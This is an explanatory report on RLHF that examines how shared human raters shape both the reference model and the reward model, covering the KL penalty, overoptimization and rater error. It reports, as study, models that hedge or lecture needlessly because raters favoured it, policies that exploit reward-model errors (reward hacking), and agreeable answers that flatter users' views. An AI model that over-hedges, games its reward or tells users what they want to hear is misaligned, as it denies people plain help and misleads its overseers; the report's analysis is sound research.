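# Shared human raters behind the supervised reference model and the reward model in RLHF

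## What do human raters contribute to RLHF, and what is the reference model for?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their responses. It suits goals that are hard to state as rules, such as answering helpfully or summarizing faithfully, because people can often recognize a good response they couldn't have specified in advance. Researchers first tried it on video games and simulated robots, then on language models, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. It is now one part of a longer process called post-training, alongside newer methods that reward a model when its answers pass a program's checks.

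The process starts with a pretrained model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Such a model continues a prompt but doesn't necessarily answer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. A model that had gone through post-training answered the same prompt in two sentences.

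### The three stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the now-standard version of RLHF, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. It has three stages. The data for the first two come from people, usually paid contractors, whom this report calls raters.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, raters write demonstrations, which are example answers to prompts, and training adjusts the network to give each demonstration a higher probability, word by word. The resulting model imitates the raters' writing and usually becomes the reference model, written π_ref. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this kind of training does not distinguish a made-up fact from a slightly wrong synonym, and that it pushes the model to put probability on every demonstration, including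 the poor ones.

Good demonstrations are also slow and expensive to write, and people find it easier to compare two answers than to compose an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give this as a main reason for the second stage. The fine-tuned model produces two or more responses to the same prompt, and a rater compares them, judging which is better. Developers then train a reward model to predict these comparisons. The reward model is normally a language model, often a copy of the fine-tuned model, with a new final layer that outputs a single score, written r̂(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y.

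The link between scores and judgments is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for contests between pairs:

P(a rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If the two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that the rater prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring response to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training minimizes the average loss over all comparisons. The loss for one comparison is −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the rater preferred and y_l is the other one. The loss is about 0.13 when the reward model scores the preferred response two points higher and about 2.13 when it scores that response two points lower, so training adjusts the reward model most on pairs it ranks in the wrong order.

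This formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their disagreements are noise around one common scale of quality, a point Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) make at length in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Such noise averages out as comparisons accumulate, but the reward model will learn a leaning shared by most raters as if it were quality.

The learned reward, r̂, is a prediction of what raters prefer. The true reward, r*, is the quality the developers want. The reward error is e = r̂ − r*.

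### Why the loss fixes only differences

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves it unchanged. The added amount can even differ between prompts, since raters only compare responses to the same prompt. Comparisons can therefore show that one answer is better than another, but not whether either is good. Developers set the overall level of the scores by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, shifted their scores so that the raters' demonstrations averaged zero.

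The overall level of the rewards does not matter for training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two reward functions lead to the same ideal model if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. A reward model can therefore overrate every answer to a question by three points without doing harm, but if it overrates long answers relative to short ones, or cautious answers relative to plain ones, it will change what the trained model writes.

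### The objective and its ideal solution

The third stage needs prompts but no further human judgments. The model in training, π, begins as a copy of π_ref. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (traditionally one called PPO) makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The aim is to maximize

E[r̂(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

Here E stands for an average, taken over the training prompts x and the responses y that π gives to them. The second term is the KL penalty. KL(π‖π_ref) measures how far π has moved from the reference model, also averaged over prompts, and β is a positive number that the developers choose. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward. (Notation varies: in Halpern and colleagues' survey β is the inverse of this one, so that a larger value means a weaker penalty.)

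KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from π, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under π to its probability under π_ref. It is measured in nats. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise.

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, "heads" and "tails". The reference model gives each half the time, and the trained model says "heads" 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If the reference model had instead said "heads" only 10% of the time, the same trained model would be about 1.76 nats away, nearly five times as far. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point, that the trained model is penalized for making responses likelier that the reference model rarely gives. The penalty is small for making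 a response likelier if the reference model already gives it often.

If training worked perfectly, it would end at

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

or, in the usual shorthand, π ∝ π_ref·exp(r̂/β). The term Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, and it is there only to make the probabilities add up to one. Lambert's derivation is short. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximization into a minimization, and the thing to be minimized can be rearranged into the KL divergence between π and the distribution above, minus log Z(x). Nothing that π does can affect Z(x). A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best π is that distribution.

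Under this formula, the trained model's odds of giving y₁ rather than y₂ are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp((r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂))/β). Both Z(x) and the arbitrary level of the reward cancel out. In the coin example, if the reference model gives even odds, reaching 90% "heads" takes a reward gap of about 2.2β. If it gives "heads" only 10% of the time, the gap must be twice as large. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows that the trained model's habits come from both the reference model and the reward, which each contribute one factor to every probability.

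Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the language model directly to the comparisons without training a separate reward model. DPO keeps the same kind of reference model, and the trained model's implicit reward is β·log(π/π_ref).

### Overoptimization, and why the reference model counts as safe

The penalty exists because the reward model is imperfect, so training can continue past the point where a higher learned reward means a higher true reward. This is called overoptimization. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model can also score well on new prompts, but the score no longer tracks what the developers wanted.

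Stiennon and colleagues saw this happen with human judges. They trained several summarization models against one reward model, using penalties of different strengths, and asked raters to compare the results with summaries written by people. A little optimization improved the summaries, but more made them worse, and in the most heavily optimized models the reward model's scores were inversely related to the raters' preferences.

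Human judgments are too expensive to measure in detail how response quality changes as a language model moves away from its starting point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the raters with a large "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then trained language models against the smaller reward models. As KL divergence from the initial model grew, the gold model's score rose and later fell. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, and its effect was much like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

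In a later experiment, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, again used a larger reward model as the stand-in for true reward. Their starting model scored 16.37 on it. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty they found raised it to 16.81. Most of the penalty's benefit came from preventing the drop, since the gain over the starting model was small.

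One reason to stay near the reference model is that it imitates human writing. Its responses resemble what a competent person might write, so staying near it rules out the gibberish that unrestrained optimization tends to find. Another reason is that the reward model is trained on comparisons that mostly involve responses from the supervised model, so it has had little training on other kinds of text. Stiennon and colleagues penalize departures from the reference model partly to keep responses close to those the reward model was trained on, and partly to keep them varied. Rafailov and colleagues likewise describe the penalty as keeping the model where the reward model is accurate. Laidlaw and colleagues add that the starting model is a natural baseline, because developers could simply use it if training produced something worse.

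According to Lambert, most RLHF as of 2026 still uses a KL penalty toward a reference model. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note that some recent projects have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as checking the answer to a mathematics problem. They caution that dropping it when the reward is learned makes the model more likely to exploit errors in that reward.

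The argument about accuracy does not account for raters' mistakes. A reward model that has seen many responses of a certain kind becomes good at predicting how raters will judge them, even if the raters judge them wrongly. The experiment by Gao and colleagues could not reveal this problem because it used the InstructGPT reward model itself as the gold standard, so any mistake that model had learned from its raters counted as correct.

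### Where the distance starts and where the reward points

InstructGPT hedged when Ouyang and colleagues asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately and listed the size of the cannonball, the material of the pumpkin and the distance between them as factors, before saying that the pumpkin might break. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, which may have led raters to favor hedged answers and the reward model to learn that preference.

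That explanation concerns the comparisons, but the same people also wrote the demonstrations, following the researchers' instructions. If raters who like hedged answers also write them, the reference model hedges before reinforcement learning begins, and the reward model scores hedging too highly. Training then pushes the model to hedge more, and the KL penalty does little to prevent this because the reference model already hedges often. The trained model could end up hedging a great deal while its measured distance from the reference stays small, which developers take as a sign that little has gone wrong.

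The same human raters provide the data for both the supervised reference model and the reward model. RLHF trains the policy to increase its reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The usual case for this penalty depends on the reference model acting as a check on the reward model, but it may not do so when both models have learned the same mistake from the raters.

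## How often do the same raters supply both kinds of data, and why?

Raters' mistakes can reach both models in several ways. Most directly, the same people may write the demonstrations and judge the comparisons. A developer may also hire different people for the two jobs through one vendor, a company that recruits, trains and pays raters on the developer's behalf. Or the two groups may share only written instructions.

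Sharing raters, sharing instructions and sharing a vendor pass different mistakes on to both models. If one rater thinks every good answer should open with an apology, that habit reaches both models only if the same rater writes answers and judges them. If the instructions ask for an apology, the habit reaches both models even when different people do the writing and the judging. A shared vendor is an intermediate case, since its raters may have taken the same tests and learned from the same trainers.

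Nobody appears to have surveyed how often the same raters supply both kinds of data. Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and the evidence comes mostly from the few developers that have described their data in detail.

### InstructGPT: one team for everything

The fullest account concerns InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. The same team wrote the demonstrations, ranked responses for the reward model and carried out the main evaluations of the finished models. The training data included demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for about 33,000. Each ranking covered four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairs, so comparisons far outnumbered demonstrations. The published account does not break the work down by contractor,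 so some people may have done much more of one job than another.

The contractors also wrote nearly nine in ten of the prompts in the demonstration training set and about a fifth of those in the comparison set. OpenAI's customers supplied the rest. The nine-in-ten figure overstates how much separate writing the contractors did, because the researchers built several training examples from a single instruction.

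The researchers tested candidates on both writing and ranking responses, using their own judgment as the standard. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model responses, and the researchers checked how often these answers matched their own, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. Candidates also wrote responses to a few sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, with a soft cutoff at 6. After hiring the team, the researchers wrote the instructions for both tasks and settled hard cases in a shared chat room.

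Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing raters who agree with them aligns the model to their own preferences as researchers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats InstructGPT as a clear example of what it calls the extension model, in which raters extend the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers could label themselves. On this view, the purpose of screening is to find raters who agree with the researchers. But if the researchers are wrong about what makes a good answer, their screening favors people who will make the same mistake both when writing answers and when judging them.

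Even after screening, the contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, and most comparisons had a single judge because of cost. The researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but reversed that priority for the final evaluations. Even a small team can therefore use the same people for different tasks without giving them the same instructions, although InstructGPT's demonstrations and comparisons shared both people and instructions.

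Ouyang and colleagues report that they picked their supervised models by reward-model score, which they had found to predict human preferences better than validation loss, the average loss on held-out demonstrations. They used the same score to pick the best versions of two rival models fine-tuned on public datasets and the best prompt for plain GPT-3. InstructGPT did not use any of these supervised models as the reference for the KL penalty. If it had, there would have been a further link between reward and reference, because errors in the reward model would have affected the choice of reference.

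But those supervised models were baselines for the evaluations. An appendix describes separate models that served as the starting point for reinforcement learning and as the reference for the penalty. The researchers trained these for two passes over the demonstrations instead of sixteen, mixed in 10% pretraining text, and picked the learning rate that gave low losses on held-out demonstrations and held-out pretraining text. So they did not use the reward model to choose InstructGPT's reference model. The two models are still linked through the raters, since a low loss on held-out demonstrations means the reference model closely imitates the same 40 contractors.

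### Llama 2: one entrance exam and one set of safety guidelines

Meta's project a year later was far larger. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 comparisons per demonstration. It does not report how many people supplied both kinds of data.

Meta put candidates for all of its data collection tasks through the same four tests. The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. In the second, candidates answered questions on sensitive topics, ranked answers and wrote two of their own. In the third, they graded and ranked answers to 31 questions, and passed if they agreed with Meta's staff on more than 26. In the last, they wrote responses to at least six prompts, which Meta's staff graded by hand. Everyone who passed had shown that they could both write and judge to Meta's standards. However many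 of them went on to do both kinds of work, they were close to a single rater pool, meaning a group with common recruitment, screening and instructions.

The instructions overlapped most clearly on safety. Under Meta's guidelines, the ideal response to a risky prompt first deals with any immediate danger, then explains the risks, then adds further information if possible. Raters followed these guidelines when they wrote safety demonstrations. When they compared responses to risky prompts, they chose the safest one under a set of guidelines, for which Touvron and colleagues refer readers to the same passage. If this sequence is wrong for some questions, perhaps because it lectures a person who needed a short answer, raters will write the lecture into demonstrations and prefer it in comparisons, even if different people do the two tasks.

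Meta trained its reward models on a mix of its own comparisons and public datasets from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Part of the reward therefore came from people outside Meta's pool of raters, which reduced how much the reward models had in common with the supervised model. Touvron and colleagues saw no harm from the mix and thought it might make the reward harder to exploit.

Meta built its reward models from versions of its chat model so that both would have the same information, since a mismatch might lead the reward model to favor made-up facts. But a reward model that starts as a copy of a chat model inherits what that model learned from its demonstrations, even if the developer hires entirely separate judges. OpenAI happened to avoid this for InstructGPT, whose final reward model started from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets, although Ouyang and colleagues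 found that starting from the supervised model gave similar results.

### Llama 3: the reward model picks the reference model's lessons

By the next generation, people were writing few of the answers that Meta used for fine-tuning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each with the same basic steps:

1. Raters compare pairs of responses, and Meta trains a reward model on all the comparisons it has so far.
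2. For each prompt from the raters, the best available chat model writes between 10 and 30 answers. The reward model scores them, and the top one becomes a fine-tuning example. This is called rejection sampling.
3. Meta fine-tunes the pretrained model on these examples and on other data, most of it also written by models.
4. Meta trains the result further with DPO, using the most recent comparisons.

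In DPO, the fine-tuned model normally serves as the reference. The comparisons used in the last step also helped train the reward model in the first step, so the same judgments shape both the reference model and the reward that moves the trained model away from it. This connection is tighter than in InstructGPT, where one team produced two sets of data.

If raters tend to prefer long answers, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, so the longest of the 30 candidates is more likely to become a fine-tuning example. The reference model then writes longer answers before DPO begins, and DPO makes them longer still. The KL divergence from the reference model measures only the change made during DPO.

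The first shift, from fine-tuning on the selected answers, is not necessarily small. If a model reproduced those answers perfectly, its KL divergence from the model that wrote the candidates could be as much as ln K − (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of candidates. That is about 1.4 nats for 10 candidates and 2.4 nats for 30. Real fine-tuning won't match this exactly, because it includes other data and the model imitates the answers imperfectly.

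Meta also used the reward model to filter fine-tuning examples. It counted an example as high quality if its reward-model score was in the top quarter or if a version of Llama 3 gave it the maximum score. The two methods often disagreed, so the filter let in some answers with reward-model scores below the top quarter.

The same rater could still both compare responses and write. After choosing the better of two responses, a rater could edit it or prompt the model to improve it, and Meta ranked the edited version above both originals. These edits entered the comparison data, but the paper doesn't report whether they also became demonstrations.

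How much shared raters mattered depended on the subject. The multilingual fine-tuning data was 2.4% human annotations and 18.8% answers picked by rejection sampling, and the rest came from existing datasets and translated reasoning problems. For code, Meta generated about a million dialogues and kept only those whose programs passed automatic checks, including tests the model had written. For mathematics, it filtered solutions by whether they reached the correct answer. Raters' tastes have little influence on whether a program runs, so shared raters matter mostly for open-ended writing, advice and conversation.

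Meta had already used rejection sampling to train Llama 2, and for the final versions it then ran PPO on the resulting model. It is hard to tell how many other developers do the same. Lambert notes that published work rarely explains how developers choose the prompts and reward model for rejection sampling, or where they place it in the training sequence.

### When models write and judge

Not all RLHF systems have started from human demonstrations. Anthropic's 2022 assistant seems to have started without them. Its initial model learned to imitate its own behavior under a long prompt that described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, so Anthropic's raters could influence the reward without having written the reference model's training examples.

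Later that year Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, which, as Touvron and colleagues summarize it, partly automates both stages. The model critiques and revises its own answers, and the revisions replace human demonstrations. A model also replaces human raters in ranking responses. Both steps rely on a written list of principles, the constitution, which serves the same purpose as the rater instructions for InstructGPT. The two stages therefore share guidance by design, and a badly worded principle can affect both the revised answers and the rankings.

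According to Lambert, early post-training relied heavily on carefully written human answers, but by 2026 developers mostly asked people for prompts and for help with tasks at the limit of what models could do. Many new teams also use AI feedback or reward models released by others instead of human comparisons. For these teams, the relevant question is often whether the same model, or family of models, supplies both the examples and the judgments.

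The experiments in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) use direct Nash optimization, which trains a model on pairwise judgments of responses. In some runs, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct judged responses for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The method also uses a target response for each prompt. If the larger model also wrote those, the smaller one learned from both its writing and its judgments, much as InstructGPT learned from its contractors. Whether this happened is unknown, because the researchers did not record where the target responses in these runs came from. Even if it didn't, Meta had trained both models, so a bias of Meta's raters could have been present in both before the experiment began.

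Human judgments can also influence the labels that AI produces. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a series of reward models from 26 million comparisons, far more than people could check. They began with public data and had a language model draft a guideline for judging each pair. Human annotators then judged a small portion of the pairs, following these guidelines and a fixed protocol. They could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. When AI labelers judged further pairs, they were shown similar pairs that humans had already decided. Reward models trained on the early labels then helped to sort the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. A tendency the annotators shared could therefore affect the labels on pairs that none of them saw.

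*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe developed without collecting new annotations, uses one of these reward models, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, for its RLHF stage. The developers chose an existing open model to make the work easier to reproduce. Any separation between the reward model's raters and the people who shaped the reference model is a side effect of using another organization's reward model. It is also hard to verify, because the Skywork team took its comparisons from more than 40 public sources, and a project that fine-tunes on public data may draw on some of the same ones.

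Switching to a different public reward model may not add much independence either. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a popular test of reward models, were built directly or indirectly on the same base model or trained on very similar data.

Outsiders can say very little about whether the same raters supply both kinds of data for the most widely used commercial models. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and a description of how its developers collected it, and that the mix of human and AI comparisons behind the latest models is unknown. Professional workforces produce much of the data, but that doesn't show who does which job or under what instructions.

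InstructGPT's arrangement, with one small team writing and judging everything, is probably less common now than in 2022, if only because people write fewer demonstrations. Shared standards and shared models look more widespread, and appear in most systems whose developers have published enough to check. That sample is small and uneven, and it represents Meta and early OpenAI better than the field as a whole.

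### The case for one pool

Developers have good reasons to use the same raters for demonstrations and comparisons, including consistency. If the two kinds of data reflected different ideas of a good answer, reinforcement learning would undo some of what the model learned in fine-tuning.

Easier communication is another reason to use the same raters for both kinds of data. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small because it was easier to stay in close contact with a few contractors working on the task full-time. They revised their instructions repeatedly during the project as they found confusing passages and refined what they wanted to measure, and each change is easier to explain to one group than to two.

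Finding and training raters takes money and time, and a developer that adds a second pool may have to do it again. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 for six weeks of comparisons as a small one. The first weeks go largely to calibration, and developers expect to throw away more of the early data than the later data. Good vendors are also short of capacity and favor large or famous customers.

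Touvron and colleagues found that models could perform markedly differently depending on which vendor or platform supplied the data. A company that has found a good vendor therefore has another reason to use it for both kinds of data.

A reward model is less reliable on responses unlike those in its training comparisons, so its accuracy depends partly on which model writes the responses, but this doesn't require a single pool of raters. Touvron and colleagues report that Meta therefore gathered new comparisons every week and used its latest chat models to write the responses. Lambert advises more generally that the responses raters compare should come from the model in training or a closely related one.

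This requirement concerns the responses and doesn't restrict who judges them. Someone who has never written a demonstration can compare two of the reference model's answers as well as someone who has. Lambert points out that demonstrations have no similar requirement, because developers use them to train a base model that cannot yet produce useful answers.

In the cannonball example, the raters who taught the model to hedge would probably approve of its answer, while raters from another pool might prefer to be told that the pumpkin will break. Raters can correct the reference model's habits when they compare its responses, but they correct fewer of them if they are the same people who taught those habits.

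Some of the other reasons pass this test better than others. A developer can get much of the consistency by giving two groups the same instructions. This keeps one rater's quirks from reaching both models, but any error in the instructions can still affect both. Close communication clears up misunderstandings but has a similar weakness, because a researcher's wrong answer in a shared chat room reaches both the writers and the judges.

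The differences between vendors are a reason to avoid bad ones, but they also suggest that each vendor's data influences a model in its own way. A developer that uses one vendor for both jobs may therefore influence the reference model and the reward model in the same way. Touvron and colleagues do not say whether the differences they saw came from careless work or from differences in style, and only differences in style would matter much here.

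Cost is the most solid of the four reasons, although the two jobs differ greatly in size. Meta collected one demonstration for every 51 comparisons, so a separate group of writers would have had a much smaller task than the people comparing answers, even allowing for the extra time it takes to write an answer rather than choose between two.

Lambert reports that John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's creators, asked whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, since that person may reward a model for agreeing with them. These two roles are hard to separate in a long conversation, because someone has to choose a response before the next message can be written. Writing demonstrations and judging comparisons are easier to assign to different people, because in the standard sequence the demonstrations are finished before the comparisons begin.

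## Which mistakes do raters make both when they write and when they judge?

Raters' beliefs and habits can affect both the reference model and the reward model, while slips mostly affect only one of them. A rater who believes that every good answer opens with a caveat will probably write demonstrations that way and favor such answers in comparisons. But if a tired rater misreads one comparison, they probably won't make a matching mistake in a demonstration. A team's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much error its two models share.

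### Four parts of a rater's error

"Error" here means a departure from what the developers want, so raters can disagree without being careless, and a unanimous pool can be wrong. A rater's error can be split into four parts. Random noise is what changes when the same rater repeats a judgment. Individual error is a tendency of one rater that others in the pool do not share. Pool-level error is shared within one pool, perhaps because of its instructions, but would not appear in another. Population-wide error would appear in any pool the developer could hire.

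Suppose a developer estimates the quality of some type of answer by averaging n labels from R raters, spread evenly over P pools. If the raters and pools are independent draws, the expected squared error of that average is

a² + σ²_pool/P + σ²_ind/R + σ²_noise/n

Here a is the population-wide error, and each σ² is the variance of one of the other parts. The formula shows what each kind of extra data can do:

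| Part of the error | More labels from the same raters | More raters from the same pool | A second pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Shrinks | Shrinks if they add labels | Shrinks if it adds labels |
| Individual | No change | Shrinks | Shrinks if it adds raters |
| Pool-level | No change | No change | Shrinks |
| Population-wide | No change | No change | No change |

If a² and the three variances all equal 1, 40 raters from one pool who supply 33,000 labels in total reduce the noise term to 0.00003 and the individual term to 0.025. The other two terms stay at 1. A second pool of the same size would halve the pool-level term.

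If the same 40 people write and judge, averaging leaves only a small part of their individual errors, but the reference model and the reward model can still share what is left.

### Slips

Comparisons contain a lot of random noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose which of two responses to a query they would rather receive. Ten of them repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. We would expect this rate if each person had a settled preference and followed it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Averaging reduces this kind of error quickly. A majority of five independent judgments, each right 80% of the time, is right about 94% of the time.

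Noisy labels also stand out from the rest of the data. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic comparisons, changing only the order of the data. For about a quarter of the pairs, the rejected response had a higher average score than the chosen one. In one such pair, the user asked how to study efficiently, and the label favored "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of usable advice. The models' scores went against this label because most of the other labels favored the opposite kind of response. If most raters had made the same mistake, all ten models would have learned it.

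### Habits of individual raters

Some raters are harsher than others, which does no harm in comparisons because a constant added to every score cancels out, but differences in what raters like do not cancel. *Two Emojis of Difference*, a 2026 analysis of emotional text generation in several languages, found both. Three raters scored eight systems on 290 items, and their average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. The differences between systems looked overwhelming when compared with residual noise. They were not statistically significant (p = 0.76) when compared with how much the raters differed over which systems were better, so three other raters could easily have picked another winner.

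Individual raters matter less when the difference in quality is clear and no one person dominates. Annotators in *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared outputs whose quality the researchers had deliberately varied and preferred the better one 66.9% of the time. When any single annotator was left out, that figure stayed between 66.1% and 67.5%. Individual error also seems to have been modest in InstructGPT, where reward models were about three percentage points less accurate at predicting the preferences of raters outside their training groups.

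Individual habits are easier to see in writing. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets that crowd workers wrote to test language understanding. They trained BERT, a language model widely used at the time, and ran three experiments.

First, they gave the model the writer's identity with each example. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The rise from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant.

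Next, they trained the model to recognize a dataset's five most productive writers from the text alone. On CommonsenseQA, its F1 scores for these writers ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. F1 combines missed and false identifications and has a maximum of 1. On MNLI, which had 380 writers and over 400,000 examples, the scores were below 0.5.

Finally, Geva and colleagues tested the model on writers whose examples were not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random split of the same size, for all five groups of writers. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. The new writers might have written harder questions, so they also moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's examples into the training data. Accuracy on that writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that the model had been unfamiliar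 with the writer. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed.

A model fine-tuned on demonstrations can presumably pick up its writers' habits too, especially when a few people write most of the demonstrations. One worker wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. With work divided that unevenly, the dataset's 84 writers average out individual error no better than about 15 equal contributors would. None of these workers judged anyone else's text, so the experiments do not show whether they would also have preferred text like their own.

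### What a whole pool picks up

Averaging over more writers does not help if they all copy the same examples. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) identified the most common word pattern in the sample questions included in the instructions for each of 14 crowdsourced datasets. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of a dataset's sample questions and 60.5% of the questions that workers then wrote. In some datasets, the pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the samples. For Quoref, which tests whether a reader can tell whom a passage refers to, about 36% of the sample questions asked for someone's name in nearly the same words, compared with nearly 60% of the finished dataset.

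Some of these patterns may be natural ways to ask the question. To check, Parmar and colleagues had graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, with and without sample questions in the instructions. "How long" questions about the duration of events made up 68% of the total with samples and 38% without. For the questions about names, the shares were 32% and 8%. Only ten people took part, so these figures are rough, but they suggest the samples caused much of the pattern and some of it would have appeared anyway.

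In Parmar and colleagues' experiment, raters copied the wording of sample questions, which is a pool-level error in writing. The nearest example in judging is InstructGPT's hedging, which Ouyang and colleagues suspected came partly from telling raters to reward epistemic humility. They didn't test this by changing the instruction, and they call for more study of how instructions and interfaces affect the data and the resulting model. Parmar and colleagues' result makes the suspicion more plausible, since raters who copy a sample question's wording may well also follow an explicit request.

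Recruitment can give a pool of raters a common leaning even without instructions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that they believed an AI had extracted from company reports. Some had already taken a survey about their attitudes to AI, and those who liked AI more missed more of its errors. Too few survey respondents came back for the main task, so the researchers added other US workers from the same platform. These workers performed like the survey respondents who liked AI more. A developer who hired from that platform in the usual way might therefore get raters who trust AI answers somewhat too much.

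Hiring people from different backgrounds does not guarantee very different judgments. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful they found each of 150 requests to an AI. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variance in ratings, or 7% counting interactions between traits, while features of the requests explained 27%. More educated raters gave lower harm ratings, and people who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ones. All 100 worked from the same instructions, so the study could not show how much changing them would affect the ratings.

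### Long answers and agreeable answers

Reward models often favor long answers, but it is hard to say how much of this is error, since a longer answer may be better. *JudgmentBench* partly checked this by rewriting the worse of two outputs to reverse which was longer, then having returning annotators judge 300 such pairs. It still cautions against reading the results simply as a length bias, because length and quality may be inherently linked.

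The evidence is clearer for agreement with the user. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people are more likely to prefer a response that matches the user's stated views. This error may be close to population-wide, since people in general like to hear their own opinions. If so, hiring a second pool of raters would not remove it.

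Neither result shows that raters write the way they judge. Raters who reward length could still write short demonstrations, because writing a long answer takes time while choosing one takes no extra effort. The reference model would then give long answers a low probability, so the KL penalty would counteract the reward model's mistaken preference for length.

### The same people, writing and judging

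No known study measures the same people both writing and judging, so the evidence that errors carry over is indirect. An analogy comes from medicine, where senior doctors watch trainees with patients and grade them. *The do's, don'ts and don't knows of direct observation of clinical skills*, a set of guidelines for medical educators, reports that doctors who watch the same consultation often grade it differently, because each applies criteria that grew out of their own training and practice. For example, an expert in interviewing patients may grade mostly on the interview. Training the graders reduces these differences but does not remove them. If RLHF raters are like these doctors, they will tend to look for the qualities they try to put into their own answers.

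Misunderstandings are probably the errors most likely to carry over from writing to judging. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants caught 82% of errors that amounted to a mistyped number but only 31% of errors that broke one of the rules for what counts as an emission, even though they had those rules on the screen. Someone who doesn't understand a rule when checking a figure is unlikely to apply it correctly when supplying one. Taking a majority vote among more raters of the same sort would not help. If five people each have an independent 31% chance of catching an error, a majority will catch it only about 18% of the time.

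The main counterargument is that judging is easier than writing. People often notice mistakes in someone else's draft that they would have made themselves. The reference model would then learn from clumsy demonstrations, but the reward model would learn from sound comparisons and could correct it. Wang and colleagues say that, for models, learning to discriminate is simpler than learning to generate and generalizes better, but this does not establish how judging and writing compare for paid raters.

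The argument is convincing for errors that come from lack of skill, but much less so for errors of belief. A rater who believes a false statement will both write it and approve it, however easy judging is. Even a rater with good judgment can only choose between the responses they are shown, so if the reference model hedges in both, the comparison can't record that the rater would have preferred a plain answer.

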